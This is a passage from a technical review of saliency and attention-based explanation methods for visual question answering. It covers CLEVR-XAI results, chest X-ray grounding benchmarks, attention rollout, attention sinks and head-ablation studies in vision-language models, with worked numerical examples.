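$$\text{rank} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_K \cap M\,|}{K}$$

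Here is an invented map of nine pixels, with the three mask pixels in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{3} \\ 0 & \mathbf{2} & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores add up to 20, and the ones inside the mask add up to 9, so the mass accuracy is 0.45. The three highest scores are 9, 4 and 3, and two of them are inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.67. If the highest score were 90 instead of 9, the mass accuracy would drop to 0.09, but the rank accuracy would stay the same. Mass accuracy is therefore much more sensitive to a few extreme pixels than rank accuracy.

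Both measures need one non-negative score per pixel, but most methods produce a score for each of the three colour channels, and these scores can be negative. Arras, Osman and Samek tried ten ways of combining them and kept the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best was usually to add up the squared scores. Squaring concentrates a map on its strongest pixels. Two pixels with scores of 3 and 1 have 75% and 25% of the relevance, but 90% and 10% after squaring. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the method's original relevance was on the object. Squaring also removes the signs, so evidence against the answer counts the same as evidence for it.

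### Results for the target object and for all objects

The table shows average results for the simple questions. The third column of numbers uses a mask of all the objects in the scene, which is the same for every question. The last column is the first divided by the third, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the relevance on objects was on the correct object.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Target's share of relevance on objects |
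|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
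| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, scored about the same as SmoothGrad. The study counted ten methods because Excitation Backprop is the α1β0 rule of LRP applied to every layer. The best version of LRP also used that rule, except at the input layer, where it used a rule designed for pixels.

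A map that ignored the question and covered all the objects evenly would put about 16% of its relevance on the target. All the methods in the table exceeded this share, most by a wide margin, so their maps depended on the question. Visual salience can't explain these results, since the other objects are just as conspicuous on average.

The two masks also show where each method misplaces relevance. Integrated Gradients put 3% of its relevance on the background and 26% on the wrong objects. The plain gradient put 34% on the background and 17% on the wrong objects. Of the relevance that fell on objects, both methods put about three quarters on the correct one.

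Integrated Gradients assigns little relevance to the background partly because of the baseline. The best baseline was the average colour of the images, a grey close to that of the floor, so floor pixels would get little relevance with any network. With a black baseline, the mass accuracy for the target object was only 0.27.

Grad-CAM did worst on both measures. It averages the gradients over all positions, which loses much of the information about which position the question made important. Its map is also coarse, because the convolutional layers reduce the 128 by 128 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers more than 300 pixels, while a small object covers 189 on average. Squaring didn't sharpen the map, since it already has one non-negative score per position, but the lack of sharpening can't explain Grad-CAM's low rank accuracy.

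The methods differed less on large objects. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, slightly above Integrated Gradients (0.80), while LRP reached 0.91. Much of LRP's advantage therefore comes from small or partly hidden objects.

For the complex questions, the study excluded counting questions and those whose correct answer was that no such object existed. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the narrowest mask and 0.91 with the broadest, compared with 0.67 and 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same.

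### Why positive-only rules did best

LRP and Excitation Backprop did best here with a positive-only rule, which is surprising because maps from such rules hardly differ from one chosen class to another.

A likely reason positive-only rules did best is that the question has already changed the activations through which they propagate relevance. This is an inference: Arras, Osman and Samek say that questions modulate the hidden layers and so lead to different maps, but they don't offer this as the reason for the result.

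A small model shows how it could work. Two objects have the feature values $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. A question about the first object sets $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$, and a question about the second does the reverse. The hidden units are

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 5t_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 5t_1)$$

The question about the first object gives $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the map for any answer whose score depends positively on both units puts all its relevance on the first object. The question about the second object gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2$, so all the relevance moves to the second object. The map therefore depends on the question but not on which such answer is being explained.

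The convolutional layers divide relevance in the same way for every question, but this matters less because each position in the last feature maps depends on only 31 by 31 pixels. Relevance that reaches the ball's position therefore can't spread across the whole image.

The results for Deconvnet support this explanation. Its backward rule doesn't depend on whether a unit was on, so the question can't influence the map through the activations. Because this network has no max-pooling layers, applying the rule at every ReLU gives two questions with the same answer identical maps, even for different scenes. Deconvnet's accuracy in that version was close to zero. It rose by about 0.15 when Arras, Osman and Samek used the rule only in the convolutional layers and the ordinary gradient in the later ones, where the question determines which units are on.

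Arras, Osman and Samek respond differently to Sixt and colleagues' finding that such rules converge. They suggest that convergence may dominate only in networks with very many layers, and theirs had 12. The two explanations are compatible. A direct test would compare the maps for two answers to the same question with the maps for two questions that have the same answer, but they produced maps only for the predicted answer and didn't make this comparison.

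The results also seem to contradict the randomisation tests, which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras, Osman and Samek suspect that those tests are too far removed from the prediction task. The two kinds of test also measure different things, since a map can change when the weights change and still mark the wrong object, as Grad-CAM's often did here.

### What the scores depend on

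Arras, Osman and Samek chose each method's settings on the simple questions and then reported results on those same questions. They acknowledge that someone explaining an ordinary model has no masks for choosing settings this way. The settings made a large difference. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the usually recommended number of samples and noise level. LRP did very poorly when the ε rule replaced the α1β0 rule throughout the network. The complex questions provide a partial check because the settings were already fixed, but they use the same scenes and network.

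Samek, one of the researchers, also had a stake in the result. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, he says that LRP came out of his work with Klaus-Robert Müller and that they were "extremely happy" with its performance. The masks limit how much his stake could affect the scores, but independent researchers would still need to repeat the comparison on other networks.

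The masks show which object determines the correct answer, but not which pixels the network used. The network might judge an object's shape partly from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. To check this, Arras, Osman and Samek repeated the comparison with only the questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target object for every type of question.

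This is reassuring, but it uses the saliency maps to validate the masks against which they are evaluated. A network also has to find the object before it can report its colour. To find "the tiny ball", it may need to compare that ball with a larger one, and relevance on the larger ball would then be correct even though it counts as an error under the mask.

### Questions about chest X-rays

Current vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, can sometimes answer a question without using the image. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example "Is there a tennis racket?" Covering the racket may barely change the model's confidence, because the wording already suggests the answer. A test that deletes pixels would then give a bad score to a map that marks the racket perfectly.

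Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, deal with this problem by checking that each region affects the model's answer. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, is the strongest recent test with question-dependent regions. It asks whether a chest X-ray shows evidence of a particular finding, and experts have drawn boxes around the relevant areas. A question stays in the benchmark for a given model only if it passes three checks:

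- The model answers correctly.
- The answer changes when an image editor removes the finding from the boxes.
- The answer stays the same when the editor alters the rest of the image.

The benchmark contains 3,940 cases across six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In 1,880 of them the model answers directly, and in the rest it writes out its reasoning first. Xiong and colleagues turned each saliency map into a box and measured its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and expert boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the average IoU in percent for direct answers in each of the three X-ray collections. Gradient-weighted attention combines attention weights with gradients, and Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn.

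| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

None of the 11 existing methods that Xiong and colleagues tested reliably found the evidence. Even gradient-weighted attention, which scored 39.2, located it only loosely. Its boxes contained almost the entire expert region every time, but the region made up only 39% of their area. A box around nearly the whole X-ray would have a similar effect.

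LRP did best on CLEVR-XAI and is near the bottom here, but the two results are hard to compare because the models, LRP versions and measures all differ. IoU penalises a map for marking only part of a region, although a model may need only that part. Arras, Osman and Samek designed their CLEVR-XAI measures to avoid this. IoU also depends heavily on the threshold used to turn a map into a box. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold on 144 separate questions, the average IoU of Integrated Gradients rose from 13.2 to 26.4, about the same as Occlusion (25.8).

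MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, outlines 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and the lungs, covers each in turn, and selects the region or group of regions whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. Its average IoU of 37.9 was still clearly the highest after the other methods' thresholds were tuned. But its list of regions comes from ImaGenome, one of the three test collections, which may have helped it there. On VinDR-CXR, it was only slightly better than Occlusion.

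The checks also leave a highly selected set of questions. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the candidate questions passed all three. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the much larger number of cases where the model answered incorrectly or editing the marked region didn't change its answer.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with different tests on chest X-rays. Every vision-language model it evaluated failed at least one of the three tests. The tests could be passed, since ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them.

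### Relevance shared between the image and the question

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that when a method ranks question words and image patches together, it can rank the patches that matter to the question too low. The paper corrects for this by estimating how much the image and the text each contribute to the probability of the response and rescaling their scores accordingly.

Ky and colleagues instead measure whether the highlighted patches and words work together. They show the model the highest-ranked patches and words, separately and in combination, and compute

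$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{patches}) - v(\text{words}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 with both, 0.5 with the patches alone and 0.5 with neither. If the words alone also give 0.5, the result is 0.45, so the model needed the combination. If the words alone give 0.9, the result is only 0.05. The full measure also includes a version that removes the patches and words.

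Across three models and eight methods, AttnLRP did best on this measure, ahead of newer methods designed for vision-language models. So LRP's poor result on the X-rays may not apply to versions adapted to transformers. But the measure has no ground-truth mask, so it can't show whether a map marks the right object.

### Testing models that take a known shortcut

Neither CLEVR-XAI nor the X-ray benchmark establishes how a model reached its answer. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training pairs of models with the same architecture to answer in different ways. The images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "Is there any red circle that is left of blue pentagon?" The red circle is the target, and the pentagon is an anchor, an object the model needs in order to locate the target.

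One model's training images always include extra red circles in places that don't satisfy the question, so the model has to use the pentagon's position. The other model's training images have red circles only in places that satisfy the question, so it can answer by detecting red circles, without using the pentagon or the words "left of". An accurate attribution method should give the pentagon relevance in the first model but not in the second. Belsare and colleagues report that widely used methods fail to distinguish between the two.

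They also count any relevance on the misplaced red circles as an error, because those circles don't determine the correct answer. This is more debatable, since the first model has to examine a red circle to find out that it is on the wrong side, and moving the circle to the other side could change the answer. A gradient map that marked such a circle might therefore describe the model correctly.

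## Attention maps in vision transformers and vision-language models

A transformer computes attention weights during the forward pass, so mapping them requires no backward pass. In a model that answers questions, the weights also change with the question. They might therefore show task-dependent relevance that a gradient map can miss, for instance when the match score between a query and a key is so large that a small change to it no longer changes the weights.

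Each attention layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A large model has hundreds of heads, and each head computes a separate set of weights for every position in the sequence. An attention map shows a selection or summary of these weights, and its meaning depends on how they were selected or summarized.

### Raw attention and attention rollout

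A vision transformer that classifies images usually has a class token, an extra position that belongs to no patch. The model computes the class scores from this token. The simplest attention map, raw attention, shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch's position in one layer, averaged over that layer's heads.

By a late layer, however, each position contains more than its own patch, because earlier layers have mixed in content from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. If $W_\ell$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, then

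$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so each position keeps part of its own input. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as a sum over paths. To find how much of a patch reaches the class token, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds the products.

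For example, take two layers and two patches. The table gives invented values of $A_\ell$, which already include the skip connection.

| Layer and reading position | Weight on class token | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

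In layer 2, the class token gives three times as much weight to patch 1 as to patch 2. Rollout still ranks patch 2 higher because it adds up the paths from the class token to each patch, which total 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39 for patch 2 and only 0.25 for patch 1. Patch 2 has the higher total because much of its content had moved to other positions before the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last of the six layers, the average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage almost disappeared in a sentiment classifier, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention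 and 0.13 for rollout.

More fundamentally, rollout cannot produce different maps for different classes, because its formula contains only attention weights, which the model computes before any class scores. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map for "dog" and "cat".

The formula also leaves out the values, so a patch that counts against a class can look like one that counts for it. The identity matrix in the formula represents skip connections, although *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also says that rollout ignores them.

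### Restoring the class with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the matrix product but replaced the attention weights with numbers that depend on the chosen class:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\; \nabla A_{\ell h}\odot R_{\ell h}\big), \qquad C = \bar{A}_L\,\bar{A}_{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}_1$$

$\nabla A_{\ell h}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, and $R_{\ell h}$ is the relevance that a version of LRP assigns to those weights. $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The class token's row of $C$ gives the patch scores.

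Suppose a single head gives a dog patch and a cat patch equal attention. Increasing attention to the dog patch would raise the "dog" score at a rate of 4 and lower the "cat" score at a rate of 1, and the reverse holds for the cat patch. Suppose also that LRP assigns both attention weights a relevance of 0.5 for either class, since positive-only rules often give nearly the same relevance for every class. For "dog", multiplying the gradient by the relevance gives 2 for the dog patch and −0.5 for the cat patch, and the map keeps the 2 and sets the negative value to 0. For "cat", the two patches swap scores. The gradient therefore makes the map differ between the classes even though the relevance is the same for both.

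Unlike the gradient with respect to a pixel, this gradient measures how the output would change if a position received more attention, so it depends on the content stored there. In an early layer, it also includes effects on later layers' attention. A drawn arrow that directs the model's attention can therefore receive relevance, as it can under AttnLRP.

The method removes negative evidence in two places. The formula sets negative products to zero, and an earlier step can turn a negative total into a positive one. The earlier step corrects a problem at skip connections, where Chefer and colleagues found that ordinary relevance propagation can produce enormous values. If the two branches contribute 1,000 and −999 to a sum of 1, a relevance of 1 becomes 1,000 and −999. Their correction rescales each branch's relevance by absolute size while preserving the total, which gives about 0.5 to each.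 This keeps the scores small, but the second branch no longer appears to oppose the output.

*In Transformer We Trust?* reproduces some of Chefer and colleagues' example images, in which their method marks the animal of the chosen class while rollout and Grad-CAM also mark other areas. These few images come from the method's inventors, so they give it only limited support. In the chest X-ray test by Xiong and colleagues, a related method, gradient-weighted attention, located the evidence only loosely.

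### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) summarises the main positions. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction.

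The second finding is easy to reproduce in a toy example. If three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of (0, 1, 0) give an output of 2, and so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). One map would highlight only the middle word and the other only the outer two.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. In one test, they successfully trained models to produce alternative weights, which suggests that attention does not always reflect what the model used. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them.

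Bastings and Filippova think that most participants in the dispute want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and overlook that saliency methods exist for this purpose. A saliency method usually covers the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step, where each position may already combine information from several inputs. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since one could use the gradients directly. They still consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate subject of research, and accept that a list of relevance scores explains an output only in a narrow sense.

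Not all of this dispute carries over to vision, because it mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) pointed out that random weights hardly harmed such classifiers' performance. In translation, where a model has to find the right word in another sentence, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones harmed performance considerably. Answering a question about an image is similar to translation because the model has to find the right part of the image. Results from text classifiers may therefore understate how much the weights matter there.

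The objection about mixed content is stronger for vision-language models because they pass an image through many attention layers. Even in translation, Ding and colleagues (2019) matched words between languages more accurately with saliency methods than with attention.

### Where the question can act

Many vision-language models process the image with a separate vision encoder and place the resulting vectors, called image tokens, in a sequence with the words. The language model usually applies causal attention, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

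If the image comes before the question, therefore, image tokens cannot attend to the question in any layer, and their keys and values are the same for every question. The question can affect only the text positions, whose queries determine what information they take from the image. The attention map can still change completely with the question, but the keys and values that represent the ball are the same whether the question is about its colour or its shape.

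Causal attention also distorts rollout. More positions can attend to early positions than to later ones, so early positions collect weight regardless of their content. Suppose three positions each spread their attention evenly over every position they can attend to. After two layers, rollout gives the last position weights of 0.32 on the first position, 0.24 on the second and 0.44 on itself, although every position that can attend to both the first and second attends to them equally. In a model that lists patches row by row, this favours the top of the image. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many positions can attend to each one.

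If the prompt comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to it, so their representations can change with the prompt. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, August 2026) studied this arrangement in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Its findings do not apply when the same models receive the image first.

Their main images showed two or three coloured shapes. To measure how strongly an object's image tokens encoded an attribute such as "red", they first found a direction for "red" by averaging the tokens of all red objects and subtracting the average over all objects. They then measured how far the object's tokens pointed in that direction. They obtained the directions from images without any text.

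They then compared the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" with the same prompt for colour. The shape prompt strengthened the representation of each object's own shape in its image tokens, and the colour prompt did the same for its colour. In Qwen, the effect on shape was larger. A heat map could highlight the same object under both prompts and not show this change.

The prompt could also mark an object's image tokens as belonging to the object being asked about. Song and colleagues used prompts that asked for the object to the left or right of a landmark, and trained a simple classifier to tell from an object's image tokens alone whether the prompt referred to that object. The classifier did well on tokens from the middle and later layers, but stayed at chance when the prompt was empty or only described the objects.

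To check that the models used this mark, the researchers calculated the average difference between the tokens of the objects in question and those of other objects. Adding this difference to the tokens of a blue cross could make the model count it as a green shape, raising its answer from one to two. These changes succeeded in about 60% of the counting cases and in nearly all cases for some other tasks. Random changes of the same size succeeded less often.

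In a further test, Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards. The model's preference for the correct colour or shape weakened, even when they froze only the last few layers. Because freezing stops all further processing at those positions, the result doesn't isolate the strengthening of colour or shape. They also added colour and shape directions at individual objects, which shifted the model's confidence much more at the object in question than at another object.

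A prompt interacts even less with the image in models that encode the two separately and only compare the results. Labrador Alonso and Alahmadi (2026), in *Vision–language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images*, applied a frozen model of this kind to 9,789 ECG images of heartbeats and trained a simple classifier on the image features and the prompt's similarity scores. Colouring the images by risk raised balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) from about 0.83 to 0.90, while naming the colours in the prompt made no difference. The prompt could change only the similarity scores, because the image encoder did not receive it.

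### Attention sinks and relative attention

Attention maps of vision-language models often have bright patches that seem unrelated to the question. Some of these are attention sinks, which receive high attention whatever the task. Attention weights sum to one, so a head must still place its weight somewhere when nothing in the image is useful to its computation. Kang and colleagues (2025) studied attention sinks in vision-language models.

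A sink can receive a large attention weight but contribute very little to the output. If a patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, it adds 0.08, while a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3 adds 0.6. The first patch would appear four times as bright in the attention map, although the second contributes more than seven times as much.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use relative attention to isolate the question's part. They divide each patch's attention under the question by its attention under a generic instruction, such as a request to describe the image:

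$$r_i = \frac{a_i(\text{question})}{a_i(\text{generic instruction})}$$

The table applies this to the beach photograph with invented attention weights for a question about the ball. It also shows the result of subtracting instead of dividing.

| Patch | Question | Generic instruction | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4 | 0.150 |
| Dog | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.5 | −0.100 |
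| Empty sky (a sink) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1 | 0 |
| Sand at the edge | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.003 |

In the raw attention map, the sky is the brightest patch. Dividing each patch's attention under one instruction by its attention under the other gives the sky a score of 1, because its attention doesn't change, and gives the ball a score of 4. But an unimportant patch of sand also scores 4, because its weight rises from almost zero to a value that is four times larger but still tiny. Subtracting the weights instead gives the sand a low score, although it favours patches whose weights are large to begin with.

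Relative attention compares two instructions, much as a contrastive explanation compares two classes, so it removes whatever they share. A request to describe the photograph would already direct attention to the dog, so a question about the dog might add little, and the dog's ratio could stay close to 1 even though the answer depends on the dog. The method also has the basic weakness of attention maps, which is that a patch that gains attention doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the model.

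### Blocking access to the image

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, did this by blocking attention from chosen text positions to all the image tokens. They set those weights to zero from a chosen layer onwards, or after the model had written a given number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and rescaled the remaining weights. Everything the model had already computed stayed in place. Their measure is the loss of accuracy:

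$$\Delta = \text{accuracy without blocking} - \text{accuracy with blocking}$$

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with the image placed before the question. In one task, the model counted objects of a given colour in a simple artificial scene. When it answered directly, blocking the question's positions lowered accuracy only if the block began before about layer 44. In a task with real photographs, the block had to begin before about layer 24 to lower accuracy. Blocking the positions that wrote the answer caused no observed loss of accuracy in either task, so the model could answer from what it had already read while processing the question.

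That is a problem for a common kind of heat map, which shows attention from the position that produces the answer. In these tasks, the map would show attention the model could do without and miss the attention it needed, which occurred at other positions in the sequence.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, however, blocking the image during the answer reduced accuracy. In the artificial scenes, blocking it after 32 tokens caused about two thirds of the loss caused by blocking it near the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss. The same question about the same image can thus require access to the image at different times, depending on how the model answers.

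Osaka and colleagues also tested whether the model still needed the image to answer a second question. The model was first asked which quarter of a scene contained a particular object, and then how many objects of some colour were in that quarter. Blocking the image reduced accuracy on the second question when the first reply named only the quarter, but had almost no effect when the reply also listed the objects' colours. A reply of equal length that listed shapes instead of colours did not prevent the loss. So whether the model needed the image depended on whether the text already contained the information required for the current question, which a heat map of one answer wouldn't reveal.

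Osaka and colleagues warn that a loss of zero after blocking a route through the network doesn't show that the model left the image information unused. Other routes can compensate for the blocked one, and individual answers can change in both directions while the average stays the same.

### Which heads carry the image to the answer

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) disabled individual heads' access to an image by replacing the heads' image keys and values with averages from other images. Disabling one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit, probably because other heads could compensate.

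They therefore disabled a random 75% of the heads at once, repeated this 10,000 times for each image, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit of the answer, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head disabled scores 0. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much head $n$ contributes. The linear model explained at least 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten vision-language models tested.

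Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in each photograph, and reworded the prompt in nine ways. The coefficients for the new wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with those for the original. This suggests that the choice of heads depends on what the prompt asks and not on its exact words, which a heat map of the image can't show. But the study used only one task, so the result doesn't show that another task would use different heads. Some heads contributed to nearly every answer, and they could make the coefficients similar across tasks too. Testing this would require comparing 0.95 with the similarity between different tasks.

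The coefficients can also be used to check attention maps directly. A head's total attention to the image had no clear correlation with its contribution. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but hardly affected the answer. An average over all heads therefore includes many that have little effect on the answer.

Kim and colleagues then applied the same procedure to image tokens instead of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention a token received correlated with its contribution at 0.70. That is fairly high, but they calculated attention after weighting each head and text position by its measured importance, so an ordinary attention map might correlate less strongly. Many tokens with high attention were still unimportant, which they attribute partly to attention sinks.

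Some background tokens did contribute to the answer. One explanation Kim and colleagues suggest is that the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in patches away from the main object. If so, a bright background patch in an attention map could correctly mark a token the model used and still mislead readers about which pixels mattered.

Kim and colleagues' findings also conflict with those of Osaka and colleagues on which text positions receive image information. Kim and colleagues found that it went mainly to the last few positions before the answer, which mark the start of the model's turn, and hardly at all to the words of the question. Keeping only the important positions preserved 98% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82% in Qwen2-VL-7B. The two studies used different models, tasks and interventions. Kim and colleagues kept only the most important heads in this experiment,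 which may have removed backup routes that were available in the other study. No text position is a safe default for an attention map until someone tests both procedures on the same models.

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) compared four tasks: answering a question, reading text, writing a caption and matching the image to a description. Each of their 12,000 photographs had annotations for all four tasks, and only the instruction and the expected answer changed between tasks. For each task, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and selected the heads whose replacement harmed performance most.

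Wang and colleagues used these heads to find important neurons, the individual units in the layers between the attention layers. Disabling the 1% of neurons they selected for a task lowered performance on it by an average of 18% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they used random heads instead, the drops were 7% and 12%, so the selected heads helped to find neurons that the task needed. They did not report using the heads from one task to find neurons for another, which would have tested more directly whether the heads were specific to their task.

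The neurons were only partly task-specific. Those for matching images to descriptions were most common in the middle layers, and those for the other tasks in later layers. But disabling neurons that several tasks shared usually reduced performance more than disabling neurons that only one task used, and disabling those shared with question answering had especially large effects. The comparison also counts all questions about a photograph as one task, so it doesn't show whether a model uses different heads for a question about the ball's colour and one about its shape.

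## What a faithful pixel map still leaves unexplained

Even if a saliency map marked exactly the pixels that mattered to a model's output, a reader might still not know what the model did with them or how it would respond to a slightly different picture.

### The same place can serve different answers

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a Siberian husky and two maps. One map shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin argues that we can know which part of the image a network used without knowing anything about how the network used it.

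She also objects to demonstrating a method only with maps for the correct class. If the maps for every class were identical, a network that was always wrong would still produce a convincing picture.

The husky example is a single image, and its two maps may be alike because the method is insensitive to the class, a flaw that a better method could correct. Rudin's argument applies even to a perfect method, since correct maps for the questions about the ball's colour and its shape could be identical.

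Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should be made with inherently interpretable models, which are constrained so that people can follow their reasoning directly. She adds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model itself, so every explanation must leave something out.

Defenders of saliency maps can accept this and reply that a partial explanation is enough for some purposes. If the map for "husky" marks only the snow, a developer can see that something is wrong without knowing how the network processes snow. Rudin herself acknowledges that maps can help find which part of an image a classifier leaves out.

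To find an artefact this way, the developer has to look at the right images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that the watermarks in the well-known horse example appeared in only about 20% of the horse photographs used for training. Someone who checked the maps for five random horse photographs would have about a 33% chance of seeing no watermark, or 11% with ten photographs. The paper also cites evidence that maps may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the model uses it consistently.

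Experiments by Clark and colleagues showed that a highlighted watermark gives the developer a reason to remove it and run the model again, but does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

### Equal attributions with opposite behaviour

People often use a map to infer how a model would respond to a change, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. Three small models show why this can fail. Each computes a score from one pixel with brightness $x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

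$$f(x) = x$$

$$g(x) = 2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.4)$$

$$h(x) = 0.6 - 0.5x + 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.4)$$

The pixel has a brightness of 0.6, and the baseline is black. With only one input, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
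| $g$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $h$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The pixel has the same attribution in $f$ and $g$, but brightening it raises the score of $f$ and lowers the score of $g$. Model $h$ gives the same scores as $f$ at every brightness above 0.4, yet the pixel's attribution in $h$ is zero. We therefore can't infer from a positive attribution that increasing a feature would increase the output, or from a zero attribution that the model ignores the feature. The zero-attribution case also limits Rudin's concession, because a region with no relevance under a complete method may still affect the output.

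All three attributions are correct for the comparison between a black pixel and one of brightness 0.6, but it is a mistake to treat them as information about small changes around 0.6.

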